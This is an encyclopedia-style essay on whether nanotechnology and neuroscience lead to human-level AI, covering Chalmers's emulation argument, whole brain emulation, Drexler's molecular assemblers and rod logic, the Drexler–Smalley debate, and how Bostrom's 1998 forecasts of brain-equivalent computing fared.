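# Nanotechnology and neuroscience as routes to human-level artificial intelligence

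## The argument and the terms it uses

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a machine system that can do roughly everything a human mind can, about as well. Since the 1980s, some forecasters have argued that two sciences mostly outside AI research would lead to human-level AI and then beyond it. Nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures, would supply the computers and the measuring instruments. Neuroscience would supply the design, since the brain is the one generally intelligent system already available to study. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a version of this argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where computers catch up with the brain's processing power while neuroscientists work out how the brain learns.

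Versions differ in emphasis, but the common argument has five steps:

1. The brain is a physical system, and its activity produces intelligence.
2. Neuroscientists can find out how it does this, at least well enough for engineers to reuse the principles or copy the parts.
3. Nanotechnology can provide computers fast enough to run the result, and instruments fine enough to collect the data.
4. People can therefore build human-level AI.
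5. Faster hardware, copying and redesign will then carry that AI past the human level.

Faster hardware would let the same artificial mind do more thinking in an hour. Copying would transfer everything one system had learned to any number of others, which no human teacher can do. Redesign means that AI systems take over the work of improving AI systems, and the improved systems then do that work better.

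These steps can support a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that nothing in physics or biology rules out reaching human-level AI by this route, given enough time. The strong claim is that nanotechnology and neuroscience determine how fast AI advances, either because progress so far has depended on them or because further progress will. Someone can accept all five steps and still reject the strong claim. Even if a method for copying a brain worked on paper or in a laboratory, engineers who never studied the brain might reach human-level AI decades before anyone got there by copying one.

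### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), put the weak claim into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. By "emulation" he means a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is close enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. In paraphrase:

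1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the ability to emulate that machine before long.
3. Emulating it will produce AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something intervenes.

A machine here means a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. Other organs fit that description, and Chalmers sees no good evidence that the brain is an exception. He supports the premise about ability by arguing that if a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes to any level of accuracy, it can simulate any machine made of them. "Before long" means within centuries. Possible obstacles include a nuclear war, a ban, and lack of interest.

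Philosophers have disputed every premise. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that humans are more than machines. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computer could emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block held that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers avoids Searle and Block's objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because a system with superhuman outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

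Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of cultural studies, raised a more practical objection, that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered by pointing to how much time he had allowed. He thought it more than likely that by the end of this century people will simulate individual cells, their connections and the way those connections change with experience. He added a second century for whatever else inside neurons matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these estimates were rough guesses.

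The reply is a fair defence of the weak claim. It does not support the strong one, because a technique that arrives around 2300 cannot determine the pace of a field that changes every few months. Chalmers did not claim that it does. He wrote in 2010 that his arguments leave open how AI will first arrive, and he included machine learning and artificial evolution among the possible routes. He also thought the main bottleneck was software, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive.

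His paper also exposes a gap in the argument from human-level to greater-than-human AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. Ordinary reproduction fails this test, he observes, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may fail too, because past a certain point, a more accurate copy of a person is no more intelligent. Running the copy faster would not make it more intelligent either, because he treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities. Emulation would still be useful, since fast emulated researchers might find a better method, or people might modify an emulated brain or learn enough from it to design something new. But in each case, the increase in intelligence would depend on a further source of improvement, not on emulation alone.

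### Neurons, operations and training

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends signals, and the human brain has tens of billions of them. Most neurons signal by spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. A spike travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. Each signal makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, and much of learning seems to consist of changes in those strengths.

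Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, are loosely modelled on this arrangement. Their units do simple sums, and adjustable numbers called weights stand in for synapses. Nearly all of these networks are trained by backpropagation. A program compares the network's output with the desired output, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Researchers disagree about whether brains do anything similar, and the answer affects how much of the success of neural networks should be credited to neuroscience.

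A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a computer performs each second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A computer that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a million seconds, or about twelve days, performs 10²¹ FLOP. People who compare computers with brains often confuse the two quantities. Estimates of the brain's processing power are speeds, and a machine fast enough to run a human-level system might still need years to train one.

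### Three routes to human-level AI

How much AI depends on nanotechnology and neuroscience varies with the way people try to build it.

In AI built from scratch, which some authors call "de novo" AI, engineers devise their own methods instead of copying the brain. This approach requires AI research and a great deal of hardware. Strictly speaking, it requires no neuroscience or instruments for observing brains, and nanotechnology contributes only by improving chips. Most modern machine learning belongs in this category, although the boundary is unclear because neural networks began as a rough model of nervous tissue.

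Brain-inspired AI uses principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom described the hope that researchers might learn enough of the brain's basic computational principles to program them into computers, without getting all the biological details right. He listed a few that were already known: the brain is a network of neurons, it learns partly from reward, and it processes perceptions in a hierarchy of stages. This route depends on neuroscience more for concepts than for data. Better instruments would speed it up, but a good idea drawn from crude measurements could be enough. Bostrom and others call the result "neuromorphic" AI, which is confusing because engineers also use the word for chips whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses.

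Whole brain emulation aims to build a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain does. In the usual proposal, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them under microscopes. Software then traces the cells from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses that join them. Modellers add equations for how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, and a computer runs the resulting model.

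In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and Bostrom set out this programme in detail. They distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which matches only outward results. In their formal version, a system has a state *x(t)* at time *t*. The state changes by the rule *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, where *I* is the input, and the system produces an output *O(t) = g(x(t))*. A second system, with rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states.

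No model of a brain could pass even the test for simulation if it were applied strictly. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow until the outputs diverge. As few as three neurons can behave this way. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the practical difference between the two kinds of model with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one, because a diary contains far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

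Whole brain emulation needs far more data than the brain-inspired route, and less theory. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that an emulator needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. If they are right, people could emulate a mind without knowing why a piece of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is organised as it is, or how the mind produces intelligence. The difficulty is deciding which parts to include. Besides neurons and synapses, the candidates include hormones, the supporting cells called glia, and the many chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the choice among them as an open empirical question.

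This route also needs more hardware than any other. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single modern graphics chip can deliver, and one to two terabytes of memory, several times the 288 gigabytes that the largest such chip held in 2025. For brains of this size and above, memory and the speed of the links between chips are now tighter limits than raw computing speed.

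Specialists disagree about which instruments brain emulation would require. An electron microscope shows the wiring of a dead brain but none of its activity. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) doubts that emulation will succeed without nanoscale neural probes, mostly hypothetical devices small enough to record inside living tissue at the scale of synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that large-scale scanning, combined with laboratory experiments on neurons, could be enough.

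Work on one route can also advance another. Bostrom expected that work on emulation would probably contribute to brain-inspired AI before anyone had emulated even a crude human mind. An emulation project could therefore fail at its stated aim and still advance AI, which makes its effect on the field harder to judge.

### Two senses of nanotechnology

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. In the broad sense, nanotechnology means making and using structures of about 1 to 100 nanometres. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative defines the field similarly in *About Nanotechnology*, as the understanding and control of matter at roughly those sizes, where materials can show unusual properties that allow new applications. Modern computer chips clearly fit the broad sense, as do many coatings, drugs and laboratory probes.

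The narrow sense comes from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, who envisioned programmed machines that build products by positioning molecules. "Molecular manufacturing" is the clearer name for it. One part of the broad definition comes close to this idea. *A Matter of Size* (2006), from the National Academies, lists the "ability for atomic-scale control or manipulation" as part of the Initiative's definition. But moving a few atoms in a laboratory is far from running a factory that assembles computers molecule by molecule.

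Because "nanotechnology" has two senses, it is easy to give a forecast more or less credit than it deserves. The forecast that "nanotechnology will supply the computers for AI" is true if it refers to chips with nanometre-scale parts, but it needs separate evidence if it refers to molecular manufacturing. The broad sense also covers nearly any tool that works at the scale of a synapse, whether or not it resembles Drexler's machines, because much of the machinery inside a living cell is 100 nanometres across or smaller.

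### Three questions for each case

A technology can be real, impressive and still irrelevant to how fast AI advances. Three questions help to tell these things apart:

1. Was the thing achieved?
2. Did AI progress use it?
3. Would AI have been slower without it?

The weak claim gains support if somebody has built the device, finished the map or run the model. Failure to do so by a promised date is only limited evidence against the claim, because it does not show that the thing is impossible, though it does count against whoever promised the date.

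If AI researchers relied on a chip or borrowed an idea from brain science, their papers and machines should show it. A resemblance between a brain and a program is weaker evidence of borrowing, because engineers and evolution can arrive at the same solution independently.

The hardest question to answer is whether AI would have developed more slowly without the contribution, and the strong claim depends on the answer. Researchers may use an idea from neuroscience that someone would have found a year later by trial and error. The best evidence is usually rival methods from the same period that performed about as well, or groups that reached the same result without the borrowed idea. For technologies that nobody has built yet, the question is whether AI will have to wait for them. If human-level AI arrives by another route first, a brain emulation completed afterwards would still prove the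 weak claim, even though it played no part in producing that AI.

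## Drexler's molecular computers

K. Eric Drexler's forecast of thinking machines began with a paper on protein design, *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981). In it, he proposed that once chemists could design protein molecules, they could build machinery that holds reactive molecules in place with atomic precision. He thought better computers would be one result. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he expanded this proposal into a forecast about technology in general and devoted the fifth chapter to AI.

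The opening chapter, which also appears in the 2007 edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, contrasts bulk technology, which moves atoms in large groups to make anything from flint axes to silicon chips, with molecular technology, which would control atoms individually. Drexler cited the ribosome as proof that this is possible. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that link amino acids into proteins by following instructions on a strand of RNA. He expected engineers to start by making motors, bearings and arms from proteins too. Because protein machines fail when they dry out or get hot, engineers would then use them to build tougher machines from materials such as diamond.

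Drexler's goal was the assembler, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes as a factory smaller than a living cell, with conveyor belts inside and arms outside. The arms would press molecules together so that they bond at a chosen spot, a process called mechanosynthesis. An assembler could also copy itself in about 15 minutes, so one would become tens of billions within ten hours. The book includes Drexler's statement that assemblers would be unable to build some possible structures.

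### Why assemblers would lead to AI

Drexler divided AI into two kinds. Technical AI deals with the physical world, for example by designing engines or planning experiments. Social AI deals with human minds, and its natural goal is to pass Alan Turing's test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be mistaken for a person. Drexler thought technical AI could transform the world by itself, because a program could be an excellent engineer without understanding people.

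One of Drexler's examples was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised its own rules of thumb. In 1981 it designed the fleet that won a national tournament in a space-battle game with a long rulebook, although Lenat had helped by weeding out its bad ideas. Drexler's distinction between the two kinds of AI has held up less well than his point about engineering, because the language models that now write software also hold conversations.

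Drexler proposed using assemblers both to study the brain and to copy it. They would build virus-sized instruments that neuroscientists could use to examine the brain cell by cell and, where necessary, molecule by molecule. They would also build electronic circuits arranged like the brain's, with a tiny mechanical computer and an assembler beside each artificial synapse. The computer would monitor the signals passing through the synapse and direct the assembler to rebuild the connection, as learning does in living tissue. If engineers copied the brain's structure closely enough, they would not need to understand how it produced thought.

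Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres a second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. The device would also be more compact than a brain, so its signals would have less distance to cover. Drexler therefore thought it could run ten million times faster than a brain if engineers could keep it cool. His more cautious design would run a million times faster. It would be a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, drawing 15 megawatts and heating three tonnes of cooling water a minute almost to boiling.

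Drexler wrote that it would do as much design work every ten seconds as a human engineer does in a year. The arithmetic is right, since ten seconds multiplied by a million is about 2,800 hours, or eight hours a day for most of a year. But the estimate counts only thinking time. Engineers also wait for experiments, and Drexler needed fast simulators and more assemblers to remove that delay. The estimate also assumes that the copy works.

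Drexler thought AI would also advance nanotechnology. Technical AI would take over more and more design work, including the design of assemblers, so progress in either field would speed up the other. He did not think assemblers had to wait for AI, though. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle went further, predicting that people could probably build basic self-copying machines "long before an AI can be built", since evolution had produced the first replicators billions of years before human intelligence.

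### How rod logic computes

*Engines of Creation* was a popular book with few calculations. Drexler provided more in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), written under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In 1992 he published *Nanosystems*, a technical book that covers thermal vibration, friction and energy loss before it covers computers.

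The computer in *Nanosystems* is mechanical because moving parts were easier to analyse with the methods of 1992, although Drexler expected molecular electronics to be faster. A mechanical computer can still be fast if it is small enough. Signals carried by moving rods travel about 100,000 times slower than electrical signals, but they arrive sooner in a machine a million times smaller.

Drexler called the design rod logic. Each rod is a stiff molecule with knobs along its length, and it slides in a channel. Its two positions, about a nanometre apart, stand for 0 and 1. A gate, the basic unit that combines bits, works like this:

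1. Two input rods move into position and stay there.
2. An output rod crosses both of them at right angles. At each crossing, a knob on the input rod either blocks the path of a knob on the output rod or leaves it clear.
3. A clock mechanism pulls on the output rod through a spring. If both crossings are clear, the rod slides. If either is blocked, the spring stretches and the rod stays where it is.
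4. The output rod locks in place, and its other knobs become inputs for the next set of rods.
5. When the result is no longer needed, the clock reverses these movements, and the springs give back most of the energy they stored.

Suppose an input rod at 0 blocks the crossing and an input rod at 1 clears it. The output rod then moves only if both inputs are 1. If "moved" counts as 0 and "stayed" counts as 1 in the next stage, the result is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers can build any digital circuit, including a whole processor, from NAND gates alone.

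Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes Drexler's benchmark design for rod logic, which it calls perhaps the best-characterised mechanical nanocomputer. A million gates fit in a cube 400 nanometres on a side, so each gate has a space about four nanometres across. The processor runs at about a billion cycles a second and uses about 60 billionths of a watt. According to the book, this amounts to about 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt.

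Heat would limit how densely engineers could pack these processors. The same figures imply that a solid cubic centimetre of rod logic would give off about a megawatt, so a large machine would need to be mostly cooling channels or run far more slowly.

### The Landauer limit and the brain's 20 watts

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy, a measure of disorder, of *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting the bit to 0 regardless of its earlier value removes that entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, at least as much entropy must go into the surroundings, and at temperature *T* that means releasing heat of at least

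*E = kT* ln 2.

At room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which at that minimum would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits every second.

This is an upper limit, not an estimate of how much the brain computes. A neuron uses more than a billion times the Landauer limit in energy to produce a single spike. Physics therefore leaves enormous room for computers more efficient than the brain, though it is uncertain whether anyone can build them.

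Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so rod-logic operations that erase nothing can dissipate less energy than the limit. In the newsgroup post *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10\*\*-24 joules*, Merkle (1989) put the loss at about 10⁻²¹ joules each time one rod blocks or clears another, a third of the minimum for erasing a bit. The clock then moves the rods back in reverse order, restoring their earlier positions without destroying any information, so the processor erases information only when it overwrites a stored bit. On Drexler's benchmark figures, the energy used in each cycle is enough for at most about 20,000 erasures among a million gates.

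Merkle also thought that a design with fewer erasures could reduce the energy per instruction at least another hundredfold. But other technologies can also save energy by erasing less. His 1989 post was mainly about a superconducting device, proposed by the physicist K. K. Likharev, that would lose a thousand times less energy per operation than rod logic, though only at four degrees above absolute zero.

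With 20 watts, rod logic could run about 2 × 10¹⁷ instructions a second in a volume smaller than a grain of sand, not counting the cooling. Estimates of how much computing the brain does differ by many powers of ten, so it is unclear whether that would be enough to run a human mind.

### The dispute over assemblers

Critics mostly questioned how anyone would make the rods, rather than the logic. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule C₆₀, attacked the assembler in *Scientific American* in September 2001, the same month the magazine published Drexler's *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001). Smalley calculated that an assembler placing a billion atoms a second would take about 19 million years to make an ounce of material, so the scheme relied on assemblers copying themselves. He then gave two reasons why such assemblers could not work.

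Smalley called the first problem "fat fingers". Atoms do not react in pairs, because each one is also bonded to neighbours and affected by others nearby. To control a reaction, he argued, a machine would need to hold all of these atoms at once. Its fingers would be made of atoms too, and there would not be room for enough of them. The second problem was "sticky fingers": the atoms in a finger would bond to whatever it picked up, so it could not let go.

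Drexler and several colleagues replied in 2001 that nobody had proposed the machine Smalley argued against. Ribosomes and enzymes control reactions without a separate finger for every atom. They hold whole molecules in the right position, and ordinary chemical forces complete the reaction. Drexler's machine would hold a reactive molecule at the end of a tool and press it against the object under construction. The tool would release the molecule if the designer chose one that bonded more strongly to the object than to the tool.

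Drexler and Smalley argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work in water, where chemistry cannot make steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry Drexler would use if he meant to work without water. Drexler answered that his machines would operate in a vacuum and guide reactions by mechanical positioning. Smalley replied that Drexler lived in a pretend world where atoms went wherever a computer program sent them.

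Smalley's "fat fingers" objection does not rule out assemblers in general, since ribosomes exist and assemble proteins. He also overstated enzymes' need for water, because the chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in solvents containing almost none. Smalley's question about which reactions would build the machine was a much stronger objection. Drexler had a general answer to it, but no experiment in which a tool had built a small piece of diamond.

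In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Richard Jones, a physicist who works on soft materials such as polymers, agreed with Drexler that living cells prove people can make machines from single molecules. But he disputed whether cells prove anything about machines like Drexler's. At the scale of a protein, water behaves like treacle, surfaces stick together, and molecules collide constantly. Evolution produced machines that use these conditions. Proteins are floppy, and some motor proteins move by changing shape as the surrounding water jostles them. Stickiness and random motion also bring the parts of a cell together without an arm to place them. Rigid gears and rods would have to resist these same conditions.

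Part of the disagreement is about stiffness. Heat makes every part vibrate, and a part held in place with stiffness *s* typically moves √(*kT/s*) along any one direction. At room temperature, a part held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. With a hundredth of that stiffness, it moves about 0.2 nanometres, which is more than that distance. Drexler therefore made his designs very stiff and put them in sealed, dry enclosures. Jones answered that the factory would still have to bring in raw materials while keeping out every stray molecule, and that the surfaces of tiny diamond parts might rearrange themselves. These objections don't prove that the machines are impossible, but they remove the easiest argument for them, which was that nature had already built something similar.

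In 2006 the National Academies considered the question in *A Matter of Size*, a review for the US government. The committee found that theorists could calculate what such manufacturing systems might do, but that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates or efficiencies that engineers would eventually reach. It recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory to experiments. This judgement was fair, because a design can obey every known physical law without explaining how to make the first working part. Merkle had already admitted, in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, that building even a "simple" assembler directly with the technology of the day was probably not feasible.

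Drexler thought the argument had done lasting harm. At the front of the 2007 edition of his book, he wrote that molecular manufacturing had been taboo in the United States for a decade. He blamed this on the public misreading what he had said about self-copying machines. He also had respected defenders, such as the economist Robin Hanson, who judged in *My Critique Of Drexler* that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong. That may well be true of the physics, but it leaves open how to get from existing tools to molecular manufacturing.

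### What people have built since

Researchers can move single atoms. In 1989, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials using a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a needle sharp enough to push atoms. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* reports that another IBM group slid C₆₀ molecules along a copper surface like the beads of an abacus in 1996. In 1999, Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho at Cornell picked up carbon monoxide molecules and bonded them to an iron atom, a small but direct answer to the "sticky fingers" objection. A team led by Michelle Simmons in Australia reported in 2012 that it had made a transistor from one precisely placed phosphorus atom.

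None of this work comes close to a factory. In nearly all of it, researchers slowly place a few atoms or molecules on a flat surface with one needle, often near absolute zero. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham received public funding in 2008 to test proposals for building diamond this way. It flipped pairs of silicon atoms back and forth by mechanical force alone, but did not report building any diamond.

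Chemists working in liquids have made machines that do more. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University built a DNA "assembly line", on which a walking DNA molecule collected gold particles from up to three stations. The researchers could choose among eight products by switching each station on or off. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a track and joins three amino acids in a set order. The molecule takes hours to add each amino acid, while a ribosome adds several a second. These devices are programmable, as Drexler hoped, but Jones was right to expect that they would be floppy and rely on random motion.

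Progress on the mechanical computer has been only theoretical. In 2016 Merkle and colleagues published a design that replaces sliding rods with stiff bars connected by rotating joints. They calculated that each joint would lose about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per movement at 100 million cycles a second, hundreds of thousands of times less than Merkle's old figure for one rod-logic operation. The calculation depends on a computer model of friction in the joints, which nobody has yet made. Philip Turner explains how to simulate such machines in his more recent design notes, *rod logic*, but leaves the experiments to others. As of 2026, no laboratory has reported a working assembler or a rod-logic gate of the size Drexler described.

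AI advanced without either of them, and companies trained every leading AI system on ordinary silicon chips, which are nanotechnology only in the broad sense. Freitas and Merkle therefore had the order wrong, at least for any AI short of the human level. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk in London, Drexler (2018) argued that people should revise their ideas about how advanced AI will arrive in light of the systems engineers had built.

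His claim that AI would speed up molecular engineering has held up much better. In 1986 biochemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold, and some despaired of designing new ones. Drexler argued that design would be the easier problem, because an engineer can choose a protein that folds predictably, while natural selection does not favor predictable folding. He was right. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington made Top7, a protein with a shape unknown in nature, in 2003, seventeen years before the AI company DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the structures of most natural proteins. Neural networks then made design far faster, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind. Designed proteins were the first stage of Drexler's plan, and nobody has yet used them for the second, which was to build machines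 out of tougher materials.

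## Bostrom's 1998 forecast from the brain's computing power

Nick Bostrom's forecast required only that ordinary computers keep getting faster and that neuroscientists work out how the brain learns, whereas Drexler's thinking machines needed hardware that nobody has built. Bostrom put dates on both developments. He wrote *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in 1997, revised it in 1998 and added postscripts until 2008, so readers can check the forecast part by part.

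Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He outlined a case for expecting it within the first third of the 21st century. Such a machine would need hardware, software and sensory input. Cameras and microphones could already provide the input, but he still had to estimate when computers would be as fast as the brain and when people would know what software to run on them.

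### Two estimates of the brain's speed

Bostrom's higher estimate counts the signals that pass through synapses. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, an average of 100 signals a second at every synapse, and about 5 bits of information in each signal:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom put this at roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Counting one bit as one operation is a convention rather than a measurement, but he only wanted an upper bound. He thought the true figure might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together before their signal stands out from the noise, and a program could then simulate the group instead of each neuron.

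His lower estimate came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who had compared a piece of nervous tissue with software that does a similar job. The tissue was the retina, the thin layer of cells at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, set out the calculation:

1. About a million fibres leave the retina. Each reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second, which makes 10⁷ detections a second.
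2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so it needs 10⁹ instructions a second to match the retina.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the whole brain should therefore take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

This works out at 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. Moravec admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that imitate about a thousand neurons at a time.

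The estimate depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina to the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled an earlier version that scaled up by number of neurons instead of by size and gave 10¹³. The estimate also assumes that the retina only detects edges and motion. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a study for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, objected that the retina also anticipates motion, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to changes in lighting. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output more fully use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times what Moravec allowed. Carlsmith was very unsure of those numbers, though, and suspected that the networks use far more computation than necessary.

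Bostrom treated Moravec's figure as a plausible lower bound. He saw no reason why the retina should have more redundancy than the cortex. If anything, he expected it to have less, because evolution had probably optimised a simple task like finding edges more thoroughly than abstract thought.

### When computers reached those speeds

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom assumed that this speed would double every 12 to 18 months, his version of Moore's law. Six doublings would bring it to 10¹⁴, which he expected between 2004 and 2008. Reaching 2.5 × 10¹⁷ would take about 17 doublings, which he dated to 2015 or 2024, depending on the doubling time.

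An uncertainty of a thousandfold or more about the brain's computing power therefore moved the date by only 11 to 16 years. Exponential trends are attractive for forecasting because large errors in such an estimate shift the date so little. Bostrom noted that if he had underestimated the brain tenfold, the machines would arrive three to five years later. But the forecast depends on the trend continuing. He did not trust Moore's law much beyond 2012, even though he expected new techniques to take over when existing silicon technology reached its limits around 2007.

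The hardware forecast was good. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, well above Moravec's figure. Progress was still slower than IBM had hoped, since Bostrom had reported in 2000 that the company expected Blue Gene to exceed 10¹⁵ by about 2005. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2018. According to Carlsmith, Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by 2020. This exceeded even the unrounded version of Bostrom's higher estimate, well within his range of dates.

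Bostrom allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get access to machines this fast, since governments buy supercomputers mainly for other work. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to reach the necessary speed in the 2020s. That forecast was also right, if one accepts his estimate of the brain's computing power. By 2020, a single graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

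Bostrom thought hardware also explained AI's past failures. Through the 1970s and 1980s, researchers' budgets shrank about as fast as computers got cheaper, so their programs kept running at around a million instructions a second, the brainpower of an insect on Moravec's scale. Disappointing results on such machines were weak evidence of what faster ones could do. The argument was sound, and it gave computing power a larger role in AI's progress than many critics had.

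Bostrom expected processing speed to be a tighter limit than memory, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory and the links between chips now limit the largest brain simulations.

The date in his opening claim is harder to judge because 2033 has not arrived. The claim was also weaker than it looked. In his 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that by making "the case for" superintelligence he had not meant to deny a case against it, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

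### The neuroscience that was due by 2012

For the software, Bostrom made what he called a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012. They would need to know the brain's learning rules and initial structure well enough for programmers to reproduce the principles, though he did not expect them to understand the whole brain by then. A companion paper, *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000), compared the result to a toddler that people would still have to educate.

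Bostrom thought a little knowledge of the brain might be enough because the cortex is so adaptable. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, cells there became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If a child loses part of the cortex, other areas can often take over its work. The cortex also has similar circuits in different regions and even in different species, and human intelligence evolved too quickly for natural selection to have encoded much detailed content in the cortex. Bostrom concluded that the cortex starts as a fairly general learning device and gets most of its specialised structure from experience, so an engineer would have to copy only the learning device.

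He admitted exceptions, such as the hippocampus, which no other region can replace. People who lose it can no longer learn new facts. But his general picture has held up reasonably well. Carlsmith observed in 2020 that the idea of highly specialised cortical regions seemed to have lost favour among neuroscientists.

A simple learning device may still be very hard to discover. Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, considered this problem in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. She noted that the human genome would fit into about 750 megabytes, so the instructions for growing a brain must be short. But to make use of this, researchers would have to understand how genes direct the brain's development, or invent something equally effective without that understanding. She doubted that they could do either quickly.

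By 2012 neuroscientists had not supplied the principles Bostrom was waiting for, and some of his contemporaries had not expected them to. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports votes from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. The question was when we would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Of the 89 people who voted, only 16 said we already did or would within ten years, and 19 said never. In 2020 Carlsmith reported that nobody could yet reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs in an animal behaving normally.

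Bostrom was most wrong about backpropagation. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training time tended to increase dramatically as networks grew. It also needed an exact error signal for every output neuron, and he could not see where those signals would come from outside a few specialised tasks. He preferred methods closer to biology, such as Hebbian learning, in which a synapse gets stronger when the neurons it connects are active together. He thought the brain might use only two or three such rules, and that scientists were not far from knowing them.

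In 2012, the year he had guessed, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network of about 650,000 artificial neurons, which they trained by backpropagation. By 2020 OpenAI had used the same method to train GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Error signals also turned out to be plentiful, because a language model learns by predicting the next word or piece of a word, and any text already contains the right answer.

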